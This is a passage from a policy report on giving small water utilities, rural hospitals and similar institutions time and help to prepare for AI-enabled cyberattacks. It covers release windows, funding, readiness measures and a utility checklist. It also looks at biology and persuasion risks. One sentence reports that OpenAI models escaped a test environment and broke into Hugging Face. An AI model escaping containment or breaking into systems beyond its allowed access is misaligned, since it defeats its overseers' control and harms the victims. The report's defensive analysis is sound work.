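But this assumes that a specialist is free within a month. Five-day visits to all 45,000 small water systems would keep 1,125 specialists busy for a year. Finishing them within a 143-day window would take roughly 2,900 specialists. A window long enough for one utility can be far too short for a whole sector, leaving the utilities at the end of the queue unprepared.

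### What waiting costs

Longer windows have drawbacks, including some for defenders. Bernardi and colleagues note that limiting a model's spread impedes its beneficial uses as well as its harmful ones. Most people want a new model for work unrelated to security, and a delay keeps it from them.

Delay can also leave defenders without good tools during an attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a US-based site where developers share AI models. The Stack reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because government restrictions kept it from using Anthropic's newest models. A county hospital would not have the staff to run such a model, as Hugging Face did.

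In November, OpenAI gave its new GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited number of customers who carry out authorised attacks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on the programme's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. This objection gets stronger with time, because a restriction that at first holds back both attackers and defenders will mostly hold back defenders once open-weight models catch up. It will still hold back attackers on any tasks that the closed model does better.

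A paper summarised in a post reproduced by Mediafax gives some evidence of how much those without early access are missing. It covers 13 large American companies that had Mythos from April. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, but only about 40 per cent more when compared with 26 large companies from elsewhere. Even the lower figure is weak evidence about safety, because Anthropic chose the 13 companies and a disclosed flaw may not yet have been patched. But if early access helps by anything like that much, each month of it also widens the gap between large companies and everyone else.

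Critics of early access worry about that gap for another reason. One commenter on the forum post *Proposal*, which sets out the Glasswing Standard, argues that the trusted group will always consist of organisations that are already powerful, and that a few months is a significant part of a model's useful life. The proposal's author suggests rotating the groups, but the commenter doubts that there are enough trusted organisations to rotate. A small institution would benefit more from having its supplier always in the group.

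The argument about rivals is partly right. American developers can't gain much time by waiting if their rivals don't wait too, and the 2026 record suggests they could gain four or five months at most. But Z.ai also waited, if only for two weeks, so competition does not rule out every delay. A delay within that limit does protect people. Anthropic could have held back Fable 5 until mid-August without a comparable open-weight model coming out first.

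### Warnings, staggered release and milestones

Warning institutions before anyone has access is the easiest way to lengthen the window. A developer usually knows roughly what its model can do before announcing it, and AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. A warning in February would have given small utilities two more months without delaying Mythos. If the forecast had been wrong, a utility that had taken its pump controllers off the open internet would have lost little more than some convenience and a few days' work. Software makers would benefit less from a warning, because they can't repair flaws that nobody has found yet. Warnings also need to arrive early and with an offer of help, whereas the federal warning came only days before the July attacks.

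Staggered release, which gives access to one group after another, is sensible as long as the groups that need the most time to prepare go first. In 2026 the order was nearly the reverse. Large technology companies and a bank, which can patch within weeks, got access first, and most of the power and water organisations got it eight weeks later. On the timelines above, the utility's supplier would have to start 137 days before the bank for both to finish on the same day. Apple should not have to wait that long, because its patches protect so many people, but the makers of industrial controllers and medical devices should at least be in the first group.

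A developer could also tie general release to milestones instead of a number of days. Under the Glasswing Standard, each organisation with early access would regularly report whether it thinks the model is safe to release. These reports would be advisory at first. Later, release might require approval from a large majority, or might wait until few new bugs were being reported. The standard would also record how long each model takes to go from early access to general release. The next model could be released quickly if it turned up few new flaws. If companies needed twice as long to secure their systems, that would be a sign of greater danger.

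Milestones would fit the release date to the work better than any fixed period does, but the proposed ones would measure the wrong work for small institutions. Bug reports fall when software makers run out of flaws to find, which could happen before any rural hospital has installed a patch. The organisations that report might also want to prolong their advantage over competitors.

Better milestones would track installed repairs, such as the share of affected gateways running the new version or the number of pump controllers still visible on the open internet. Scanning services can already find exposed controllers, so the second figure would not depend on utilities filling in forms. However, the slowest institutions could hold up release indefinitely while open-weight developers continued their work. Milestones therefore need a final date, which on the 2026 estimates should be no later than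 about four months after the first announcement. Institutions that have not finished by then should get the next available specialists, because delaying release further would no longer protect them.

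## Delivering the help, paying for it and checking that it worked

Since the summer of 2026, several American programmes have offered small institutions free monitoring, tools or visits from specialists. These programmes are still very small. By late November, the Water Watch Center, which gives small water utilities free monitoring, had heard from about 100 of the 45,500 that qualify. That figure includes every utility that made contact, whether or not it is now harder to attack.

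### Free monitoring for water utilities

The Water Watch Center opened on 7 August, less than two weeks after attackers began locking towns out of their pump controllers. The National Rural Water Association runs it with DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project of the DEF CON hacker conference and the University of Chicago. Utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people qualify. According to the University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026), these utilities make up 91 per cent of the roughly 50,000 community water systems.

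Franklin pays five security companies to monitor the utilities' networks: Defendify, L1 Secure, Legato Security, Rapid7 and Sentinel Technologies. When a company's software detects a possible attack or a weakness, the company alerts the utility and sends a report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask Franklin for a volunteer. The centre also plans to share the companies' findings with WaterISAC, after removing anything that identifies a utility.

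Franklin began with only volunteers. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *Cyber volunteer task force aimed at staving off attacks on water utilities* (2024) lists the first six utilities, in four states. By August 2026, Franklin had recruited nearly 450 volunteers and paired many of them with utilities in seven states. The volunteers set up basic protection, mapped networks and wrote plans for responding to attacks. Jake Braun, one of Franklin's founders, describes a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. He argues that sending such a utility more alerts and assessments achieves little because "there's nobody to go do anything with it". Paid monitoring frees the volunteers to make repairs.

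Monitoring may miss attacks on pumps. Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group points out in SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026) that a service built for office computers may not detect someone connecting directly to a controller. Franklin wants to compare the five companies, which each work slightly differently, so it should first check whether each one can see the traffic to a pump.

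None of the announcements mentions a frontier model, though the security companies may well use AI to sort alerts. Vanderbilt University is building digital twins of water systems to test automated defences, but this research is not yet part of the help utilities receive.

Reports of the centre's progress differ on whether utilities are receiving help or have only contacted the centre. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, describes utilities in 26 states as receiving monitoring and assistance. Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, reports that more than 100 systems have contacted the centre. *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (Industrial Cyber Brief, 2026), from a news service that relies on AI, reports nearly 100 contacts and adds that only the first systems are under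 round-the-clock monitoring. Probably far fewer than 100 utilities therefore have working protection.

About 100 contacts in the first 15 weeks is nearly seven a week. At that rate, it would take about 130 years to hear from all 45,500:

45,500 utilities ÷ 100 × 15 weeks ≈ 6,800 weeks ≈ 130 years

The service is in its first months and should speed up, and the security companies have a financial reason to recruit. Braun wants to add tens of thousands of utilities. But he found that connecting each utility to the monitoring was among the most expensive parts of the work, and Franklin's volunteers do the connecting. Unless that gets much quicker, the centre can't grow faster than its supply of volunteers.

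### Two White House pilots

The federal government has started two pilots of its own through the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. One, Project Watershed 250, began in Texas on 31 August. Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, supports it, and the EPA and CISA are federal partners. According to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), participating utilities get a full assessment, hands-on help with repairs and "emerging defensive measures". They also get free AI tools and red teaming, in which specialists simulate an attack with the owner's permission, according to Abdullahi's *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (2026).

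The help with repairs is the most promising part, because many small utilities have nobody to act on an assessment. It is less clear what the AI tools are. SC Media's *New water sector cybersecurity program launches in Texas* lists Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops AI models, as suppliers of security and AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026) adds Google, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Forescout. Four of these companies were among Glasswing's launch partners, so their staff could in principle use Mythos on a utility's behalf. But none of the public descriptions mentions a Mythos-class model or a covered frontier model, so Watershed may not provide advance access.

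Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants. The official announcement did not specify how many would take part or when the pilot would end, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. Most accounts say it will last six months, which would take it to the end of February 2027. But MeriTalk's *ONCD Plans to Expand Project Watershed 250 to Other Sectors* quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, calling it a 60-day pilot, though he may have meant a first phase.

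Cairncross said his office would find out what had worked in the pilot and then expand it. On 26 October, 56 days after the Texas launch, he and South Carolina's governor announced Project Lifeline 250 for rural hospitals. Even the shorter version of the Texas pilot had four days left. Officials may have learned enough by then to copy how they had organised it, but they could hardly have known whether Texan utilities had become safer.

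The South Carolina pilot is due to last six months. MeriTalk's *ONCD Launches 6-Month Rural Hospital Cyber Pilot in South Carolina* lists three kinds of help: stronger network defences, backup technology that keeps a hospital working after an attack, and a search for high-risk devices in critical care. The backup technology suits small hospitals particularly well because it is useful whether attackers got in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier. Cisco, Cyera, Microsoft, Trellix and Zscaler are taking part. The announcement does not give the number of hospitals or mention any frontier model.

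Both pilots are free to participants, but nobody has published a budget or said how the government and the companies divide the cost. For a hospital, what happens after the six months matters more than who pays during them. Google and Microsoft made small hospitals a similar offer in 2024, with a year of free security assessments and heavy discounts on their products. In Montana Public Radio's *Tech giants to offer free cybersecurity services to small and rural hospitals* (2024), experts welcomed the offer but warned that hospitals could struggle to pay once the support ended. High-end tools cost at least six figures. Before installing anything, a hospital that joins Lifeline should ask what the tools will cost after the six months and whether it can remove them safely.

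### Volunteers, clinics and regional centres

Unlike Glasswing, Project Kaleidoscope is still a proposal. It is a plan by Cleaveland, who directs UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, to expand local support networks. She wants more volunteers, shared service hubs, better links between the two, and more security knowledge inside community organisations. She also wants the hubs to have early access to a frontier model, which is the only part of the plan that involves one. Kaleidoscope has not reached anyone yet, but many of the groups it would build on are already operating.

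University clinics are the most widespread of these. Students, usually under supervision, help charities, towns, schools, hospitals and small utilities for free. Some clinics write policies and assess risks, while others scan for flaws or simulate attacks. More than 40 were operating in 28 states in March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026). Six states also have civilian cyber corps, whose volunteers respond to attacks on local bodies. Cleaveland said at the same event that the main weakness is a lack of continuity, because a small organisation gets one assessment and then must carry on alone.

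Regional security operations centres, which monitor the networks of many public bodies from one place, come closer to solving that problem. Arizona, Texas, Oregon and several other states have them, and those in Texas are based at universities. Philip Stupak, the former White House official, said at a security conference in Denver in October that this arrangement gives students practical experience and helps institutions that have no expertise, according to MeriTalk. State support and student labour keep the service cheap or free. Because students leave when they graduate, a centre also needs enough permanent staff to retain knowledge of each town's network.

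Indiana's CyberTrack programme shows that a state can reach many places with a simple service. Cleaveland writes that it has reached school districts, libraries and municipal governments in most of the state's counties. But a county would count even if the programme had reached only one library there, so the total could be a few dozen institutions or several hundred.

A centre at Augusta University offers rural hospitals in Georgia assessments, managed security and a part-time security chief shared between several hospitals. HITRUST's *The Georgia Cyber Center at Augusta University's Cyber Resiliency Center* (2026) describes the programme as a model for other states. HITRUST sells the certificate that participating hospitals work towards. Its announcement does not include the number of hospitals or any measure of their security before and after they joined.

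In UnDisruptable27, the project for towns with hospitals, Corman and his colleagues assume that a determined attacker will get in, and try to limit the damage with ordinary engineering. One example is a pressure arrestor, a mechanical device that stops a sudden surge from bursting a pipe. It has no network connection, so nobody can hack it, however good their AI model is. The team first brings the utility, the hospital and local officials together for an exercise. Participants have turned out to be wrong about their insurance and about whether neighbours could help in a crisis. Engineers then work out changes for that plant, and the project's donor can help pay for the equipment.

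### The share of each sector reached

Few of these programmes publish enough data to calculate the share they have reached. Where there is no count, the last column shows either how many participants a given share would require or what share an assumed number of clients would represent.

| Programme | Published reach | Institutions it could serve | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | About 100 utilities in contact | 45,500 small community water systems | 0.2% |
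| Project Watershed 250 | None | 10,400 water and wastewater systems in Texas | Unknown; 1% would be 104 |
| Project Lifeline 250 | None | 1,400 critical access hospitals nationally | Unknown; 1% would be 14 |
| UnDisruptable27 | 12 towns planned | 6,000 towns with hospitals | 0.2% |
| University clinics | More than 40 clinics, but no client count | 91,000 local governments and 1.5 million charities | Unknown; 10 clients per clinic a year would be 0.03% |
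| Project Kaleidoscope | None, as it is a proposal | Community organisations generally | 0% |

These shares can't be added together, because one utility may take part in several programmes. A low share is less worrying if a programme has chosen the right institutions. Helping twelve towns whose hospitals would otherwise have to close within hours may do more good than helping 100 that happened to see an announcement. But most of the programmes wait for institutions to come forward.

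Coverage is also uneven across sectors. Water has three programmes of its own and hospitals have at least two, but the table has none for community banks, electric cooperatives or volunteer software maintainers. Banks do have examiners, and cooperatives can help one another. Small charities, which outnumber all the other institutions combined, have only the clinics and volunteers.

### Public money

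Most federal support for local security has come through the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion to spend over four years. To keep such a programme going, Congress has to authorise it, which makes it legal to spend money on it, and also appropriate the money. In March 2026 lawmakers were renewing the authorisation without providing any new money. In May, Corman told Congress that the programme had been temporarily extended until 30 September but still had no funds.

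In its August letter *AWWA urges expanded U.S. cybersecurity support, measures* (2026), the American Water Works Association asks Congress to pass a longer renewal. A planner should check what happened after 30 September, but another extension would not by itself provide any money. Until Congress appropriates some, it is sensible for a town to assume in its budget that it will receive none.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (a different person from the Kyield executive of the same name) has proposed giving the programme $2 billion over three to four years. He wanted Congress to take it from an extra defence budget that he expected to come to about $50 billion, so the grants would use 4 per cent of it. Spread over four years and shared equally among all 91,000 local governments, the money would come to about $5,500 each a year:

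$2,000,000,000 ÷ 4 years ÷ 91,000 governments ≈ $5,500

No town could hire a specialist for $5,500, though that amount might pay for a modest monitoring contract. The money would achieve more if states pooled it. Five-day visits to all 45,000 small water systems would cost an estimated $169 million, about a third of one year's share.

Continuing services are harder to fund than visits because they must be paid for every year. Monitoring 45,500 utilities would cost about $228 million a year if each cost $5,000, which is only an assumption. For the 2027 budget, the president requested $10 million for a programme that makes drinking water systems more resilient, including against cyberattacks. Spending all of it on monitoring would cover 2,000 utilities, or about 4 per cent.

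Other federal budgets are smaller still. Each sector has a federal agency that coordinates its security, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the agencies for education and agriculture each have roughly $250,000 a year to do this. For education, that is about $20 for each of the 12,500 school districts. It would pay for one or two specialists in Washington, who could write advice and talk to the big suppliers of school software but could not visit schools.

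Braun's proposal would require setting up less from scratch, because the US government already pays the National Rural Water Association to help small utilities, through a contract in the law that funds agriculture. Its circuit riders are experienced operators who travel between utilities and help with leaks, treatment and paperwork. A bill before Congress, the Cybersecurity for Rural Systems Act, would add cybersecurity to their work. This would probably be harder than Braun suggests in saying that Congress "can just change the number", because circuit riders who know pumps would also have to learn about networks. But utilities already let them in, whereas cold calls to utilities had little success in the coaching study.

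States can also combine money with rules. In March, New York became the first state to set basic cybersecurity requirements for water systems. The requirements vary with a system's size, and the state offers grants and help from full-time civil servants. Utilities that fought the EPA's inspections in court may find this combination easier to accept. But few states have New York's budget, and it is too early to know whether small systems there will comply.

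### Charity and company money

Philanthropy has paid for much of the existing help. Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified advertising site Craigslist, gave the Water Watch Center its first funding and also funds UnDisruptable27. If he changed his priorities, two of the main water programmes would lose support at once. In August, Franklin could afford its current work and was waiting to hear about two large grants. Braun said it can't reach tens of thousands of utilities on donations and that "eventually, the federal government has to step in and pay for this".

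Donors are still useful in the early stages, because they can act within weeks and accept that some experiments will fail. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust thinks philanthropy helps in the short run, but that towns should not rely on it for basic protection. A donor could reasonably pay to find out which of the five monitoring companies works best, and leave the permanent cost to taxpayers or water customers.

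Some companies have their own reasons to pay. Data centres use a lot of water for cooling, and participants at the Denver conference suggested incentives for their owners to help local utilities. Ee and Kraprayoon would like banks, pension funds and other investors to contribute, because they would lose money if attacks disrupted the software and services the economy depends on. Investors share this interest, but each would prefer the others to pay, so voluntary contributions may be small without a levy or matching government funds.

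AI developers have made the largest offers, including OpenAI's $1 billion commitment in September. They tend to give credits or subsidised access to their own products, which suits organisations that can already use a model. A developer that wanted to help a village water utility could pay for a visit, or for the month of engineering that a gateway maker needs to build and test an update.

### An Operation Warp Speed for cyber defence

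Ee and Kraprayoon propose a cyber defence version of Operation Warp Speed, the American government's 2020 effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. They compare the restrictions on Mythos to a lockdown, which gains time but does not cure anyone. They cite China as a warning. It suppressed the virus for two years, then had a wave of deaths when it reopened, because its vaccines were weaker and too few old people had taken them. Similarly, a preparation window is wasted if small institutions are no better protected when it closes.

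Under their plan, the government would first decide which defenders need help most urgently, then fund tools that suit them, as UPGRADE does for hospitals, or promise to buy such tools. Finally, engineers who understand AI would work inside utilities and hospitals until the tools ran properly. Kamile Lukosiute of GovAI, a research organisation, has suggested a national programme like AmeriCorps, in which Americans spend a period in public service. The new programme would train people and send them to institutions that can't compete for staff on pay.

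The plan depends on having enough people. The following estimate uses 200 working days a year per engineer, and how long engineers stay at each site is an assumption. A hospital gets ten weeks because it has far more equipment than a village waterworks.

| Institutions | Number | Days at each | Engineers needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small community water systems | 45,000 | 5 | 1,125 |
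| Critical access hospitals | 1,400 | 50 | 350 |
| School districts | 12,500 | 5 | 313 |
| Electric cooperatives | 900 | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 59,800 | | 1,878 |

At $150,000 per engineer, the total would be about $282 million, which is 14 per cent of Montgomery's $2 billion and cheap for a federal programme.

Finding the engineers is harder. If Franklin's 450 volunteers each gave five days a year, they would provide 2,250 days, or the work of about 11 full-time engineers. If 40 clinics each had 20 students, most of them beginners, who worked ten days a year, they would add the equivalent of 40 more. Together, the volunteers and students would supply less than 3 per cent of the engineers in the table. The National Guard could help in Maryland and Virginia, which have strong cyber units, but Montgomery said some states have only two or three cyber operators. Cairncross's office is planning a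 Cyber Academy that would combine training with a period of service. In September, he was still developing the policy.

The country has many more security specialists than this, but most already have jobs. If the government paid more, it would hire some away from other employers, possibly including the managed security providers that protect small institutions. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that new people take time to train. They wrote in June that open-weight models were about eight months behind the leading closed ones, but GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview in less than five. A corps that started recruiting on the day of an announcement would still be training people when a comparable open-weight model was released, so it would have to exist before the announcement.

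The comparison with vaccines is also too generous to cyber help in some ways. One nurse could give dozens of people the same vaccine in a day, whereas an engineer would need a week for one utility and would find different equipment at the next. Unlike a vaccination, the engineer's work can be undone by accident if a contractor reopens a remote connection. Large trials had also shown that the vaccines worked before anyone distributed them, while most forms of cyber help have had no such trial.

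A smaller version would be practical now. Five-day visits to one water utility in each of the 6,000 towns with hospitals would take 150 engineers a year and cost about $23 million. Adding the 350 engineers for critical access hospitals would bring the total cost to $75 million. Few people know both networks and pumps, so each engineer could travel with an experienced water operator. According to figures Corman cites, 57 per cent of operators expect to retire within ten years. Some of them might welcome this work part-time, and it would use their knowledge of manual operation before it is lost.

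### Measuring readiness

Programmes usually report what is easiest to count, such as enrolments, licences, training certificates or assessments. These figures help in managing the work, but they do not show whether a utility has become more secure, since it can enrol, receive an assessment and never act on it. Four other measures come closer to showing what an attacker would find.

The number of devices exposed to the internet is the easiest result to check. Someone scans from outside before the help arrives, again afterwards, and once more six months later. The scan should cover every modem the utility has on a mobile network, since the modem's address may belong to the phone company. The programme should report how many controllers are still reachable as well as how many devices it removed, because removing 40 devices out of 400 would leave 360 exposed.

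The second measure is the number of days from an urgent warning until the last affected device has the patch. If no patch exists, the count ends when someone disconnects the device or otherwise protects it. An average that covers only finished work can mislead. If a hospital patches nine scanners in two days and never patches the tenth, that average is two days. The programme should also report how many devices are still waiting and for how long.

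Backups need to be tested in drills, where staff restore a real system on a spare machine and time how long it takes. Many institutions have copies of their files but have never tried to restore them, and ransomware can lock a backup on the same network. For a water utility, the most important files may be the programs and settings of its controllers. A clean copy of these would probably have saved some of the July victims time.

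The fourth measure is how many hours a plant can run by hand. It has two parts, how quickly the staff can take control and how long they can then keep going. A utility with two operators might take control within an hour, but if the plant needs someone present at all times, each operator would have to work 12 hours every day and would be exhausted after a few days. The utility should compare how long its staff can keep going with the time it would take to get a replacement controller, and arrange for neighbouring utilities or retired operators to cover any gap.

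These measures cover outages better than theft. A refuge or a school also needs to know how many former employees can still log in and how much sensitive information it keeps but doesn't need. Deleting old records is free and reduces the amount of data that can be stolen.

### What a before-and-after figure can show

CISA's free scanning service looks for known flaws on an organisation's internet-facing systems and sends regular reports. CISA has advertised an average reduction of 40 per cent in "risk and exposure" during a new participant's first year, one of the few before-and-after figures for help of this kind. The figure is encouraging because it measures changes on the network rather than enrolment. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the change the service caused.

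Organisations choose to enrol, and they may do so just when they have decided to take security seriously. Some would have improved anyway. Suppose that a group of utilities has ten exposed devices each before enrolling and six a year later, a fall of 40 per cent. If similar utilities that did not enrol went from ten to eight over the same year, perhaps because the July attacks had frightened them, the service accounts for a fall of about 20 per cent:

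(10 − 6) − (10 − 8) = 2 devices, or 20 per cent of the original ten

Even this comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A scan from outside also misses stolen passwords and poor separation between networks inside the plant, and it can't show whether anyone can run a pump by hand.

Attacks on any one institution are too rare for a count of attacks to show whether the help worked. CSIS listed 55 attacks in the summer of 2026, or about one for every 900 community water systems. If a programme had helped 1,000 average utilities beforehand and the help had been useless, the expected number of attacks among them would have been 1.1. There would still have been about a one in three chance of no attacks at all, which the people running the programme could easily have mistaken for success.

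Specialists are too scarce to help every institution at once, so some have to wait, which makes a much better test possible. After the most urgent cases, an organiser could draw lots to decide the order among institutions with similar needs. It could then use outside scans to compare those that had received a visit with those still waiting, which would get the same help a few months later. Watershed could have done this in Texas, and a second phase still could. The organiser should publish the measures in advance and include utilities that drop out, because counting only those that finish makes a programme look more effective than it is.

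There is also no national baseline. Corman asks Congress to fund a regular, anonymous "cyber census" that would record how secure institutions are and show whether their security improves. Anonymity matters because a public list of the weakest utilities would help attackers, and because managers may answer more honestly if a regulator can't identify them. A random sample of a few hundred small utilities would probably be more informative than thousands of voluntary responses.

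### A readiness check for a small utility

A small utility can run the following check without waiting for a census. An operator and a contractor could go through it in two or three days, plus a shift for the manual drill. The items draw on the July and August warnings, Corman's engineering advice and the ten actions that the FBI promoted in early 2026. The American Hospital Association's *FBI launches campaign to protect hospitals, other critical infrastructure against cyberattacks* quotes the association's adviser, John Riggi, as finding "nothing surprising on the list", which is reassuring for a utility that can't afford unusual measures. The time limits are suggestions, and a utility that supplies a hospital may need stricter ones.

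| Question | How to test it | Ready if |
|---|---|---|
| Do we know what we have? | Walk through the plant with the equipment list | Every controller, gateway and modem is on the list, with its model and who maintains it |
| Can strangers reach our controllers? | Ask a scanning service to check all internet and mobile connections | None is visible |
| Are the logins safe? | Review each device and remote account with the contractor | No factory passwords remain, and every remote login needs a second step |
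| Who else can get in? | Ask each supplier to list its connections | Staff can switch off every connection, and no former employee or contractor has an account |
| How fast do we fix urgent problems? | Take the latest urgent warning and count the days | The device is patched within 14 days, or disconnected within two |
| What is too old to patch? | Mark unsupported devices on the equipment list | Each is separate from other networks and has a replacement date |
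| Can we restore a controller? | Load an offline copy of its program onto a spare | It works within a day |
| Can we run by hand? | Operate the plant manually for one shift | Staff take control within an hour, and there is a rota for three days |
| Could an attacker break a pipe or pump? | Ask an engineer what happens if valves and pumps get harmful commands | A mechanical device prevents the worst damage |
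| Who answers at night? | Have the monitoring company or a neighbour call without notice | Someone who can act answers within 30 minutes |
| Does the hospital know the plan? | Hold a short exercise with it once a year | Both sides know how long the water will last and whom to call |

The order in which a utility fixes problems matters more than the number of rows it passes. A utility that passes ten rows but has a controller exposed to the open internet is in more immediate danger than one that passes six and has no exposed controller. If a controller is visible, staff should first make sure they can run the equipment by hand, then disconnect the controller from the internet the same day. They can plan the remaining fixes over the following months and repeat the internet scan whenever a contractor has worked on the network.

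## Preparing for AI capabilities other than hacking

A new model can also be suddenly better at biology, persuasion, fraud or writing documents in bulk. Ee and Kraprayoon note that developers' safety frameworks already track biology and persuasion as well as hacking. They expect society to adapt in much the same way in each area, because the usual danger is that change happens too fast for institutions to keep up, not that one capability causes a catastrophe on its own. If they are right, health departments, election offices and courts also need time to prepare before a model is released. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber deal only with hacking, and it is unclear whether any developer offers these institutions comparable early access.

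### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restricting a model targets the first two steps, while adaptation targets the other three. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

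In one example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful.

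The table applies the three categories to the other capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to generate ideas and don't claim that any particular measure works. The entries here are also only suggestions.

| Capability | Who would bear the effect | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Health departments, small hospitals, laboratories | Check who orders dangerous materials | Masks, ventilation, early detection | Treatment and vaccines |
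| Persuasion | Election offices | Penalties for interference | Official voting information that people know where to find | Investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote |
| Fraud | Small banks, services for older people | Keep client lists and contact details private | Delays and call-backs for unusual payments | Freeze and return stolen money |
| Bulk documents | Courts, benefit offices, schools | Pay benefits without requiring a claim | Short forms, more staff | Clear backlogs and correct wrong decisions |

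### Biology

One fear about AI is that it will help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Of these participants, 76, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without them (6.6 per cent).

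This is reassuring but weak evidence. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. With only nine successes in total, the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further through most of the tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (models made success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

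Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models, tools and users are all improving. In May 2025, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with extra safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The trial cannot settle whether the much stronger models of 2026 would provide such help.

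If a later model did make a deliberate outbreak more likely, a county health department would have to notice the unusual illness, a small laboratory would have to test samples, and a 25-bed hospital would have to treat patients without infecting its staff. Using the model early would do little for any of them because it can't supply test kits, beds or nurses. It might help a laboratory technician solve a problem with a test, and trained staff can probably judge its advice better than the beginners in the trial could.

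One argument for putting money and warning ahead of early use is that biological defences take years to build. Rebuilding a hospital's ventilation or training disease investigators can easily take that long, but not every defence does. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, far faster than any earlier vaccine, though most people waited months more for a dose. In hacking, an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview in less than five months. If the delay in biology were similar, the time to prepare would run out before even a record-breaking vaccine was ready, and nobody can design a vaccine against a particular virus until that virus is known.

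Other defences are quick and cheap. Suppose that each of the 1,400 critical access hospitals has 150 employees who need a reusable mask, and that a mask costs $40:

1,400 hospitals × 150 employees × $40 = $8.4 million

A hospital could buy protective supplies such as masks within weeks if it ordered them before an outbreak. In 2020, everyone ordered at once and supplies ran out. Unlike a software patch, which can be copied for free, a mask bought by one hospital is unavailable to others. Warning all hospitals without giving the poorer ones money could therefore start a rush in which the richest hospitals get most of the supplies.

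The argument is right about local institutions, but only partly because their defences take time. Their work depends on supplies and people, so they mainly need money and warning. Early use of a better model makes more sense for the makers of vaccines and tests. It could help with their designs, although it would do less to speed up clinical trials and manufacturing.

### Persuasion

In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues wrote that the leading models were already about as persuasive as humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than humans. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. The conversations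 in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further AI moved people's opinions than each group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |
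| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

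In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of AI's effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had also chosen to take part in online studies, and few voters would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that outside a study, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

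Because a county election office doesn't argue for any candidate, its main worry about a persuasive model is false information about when, where and how to vote. Persuasion fades, so such messages would do most harm in the last weeks before an election, when the office is busiest. With a few months' notice, the office could print its web address on everything it posts to voters, tell local newspapers and community groups whom to call about a rumour, and agree how staff will check that a caller is really a state official.

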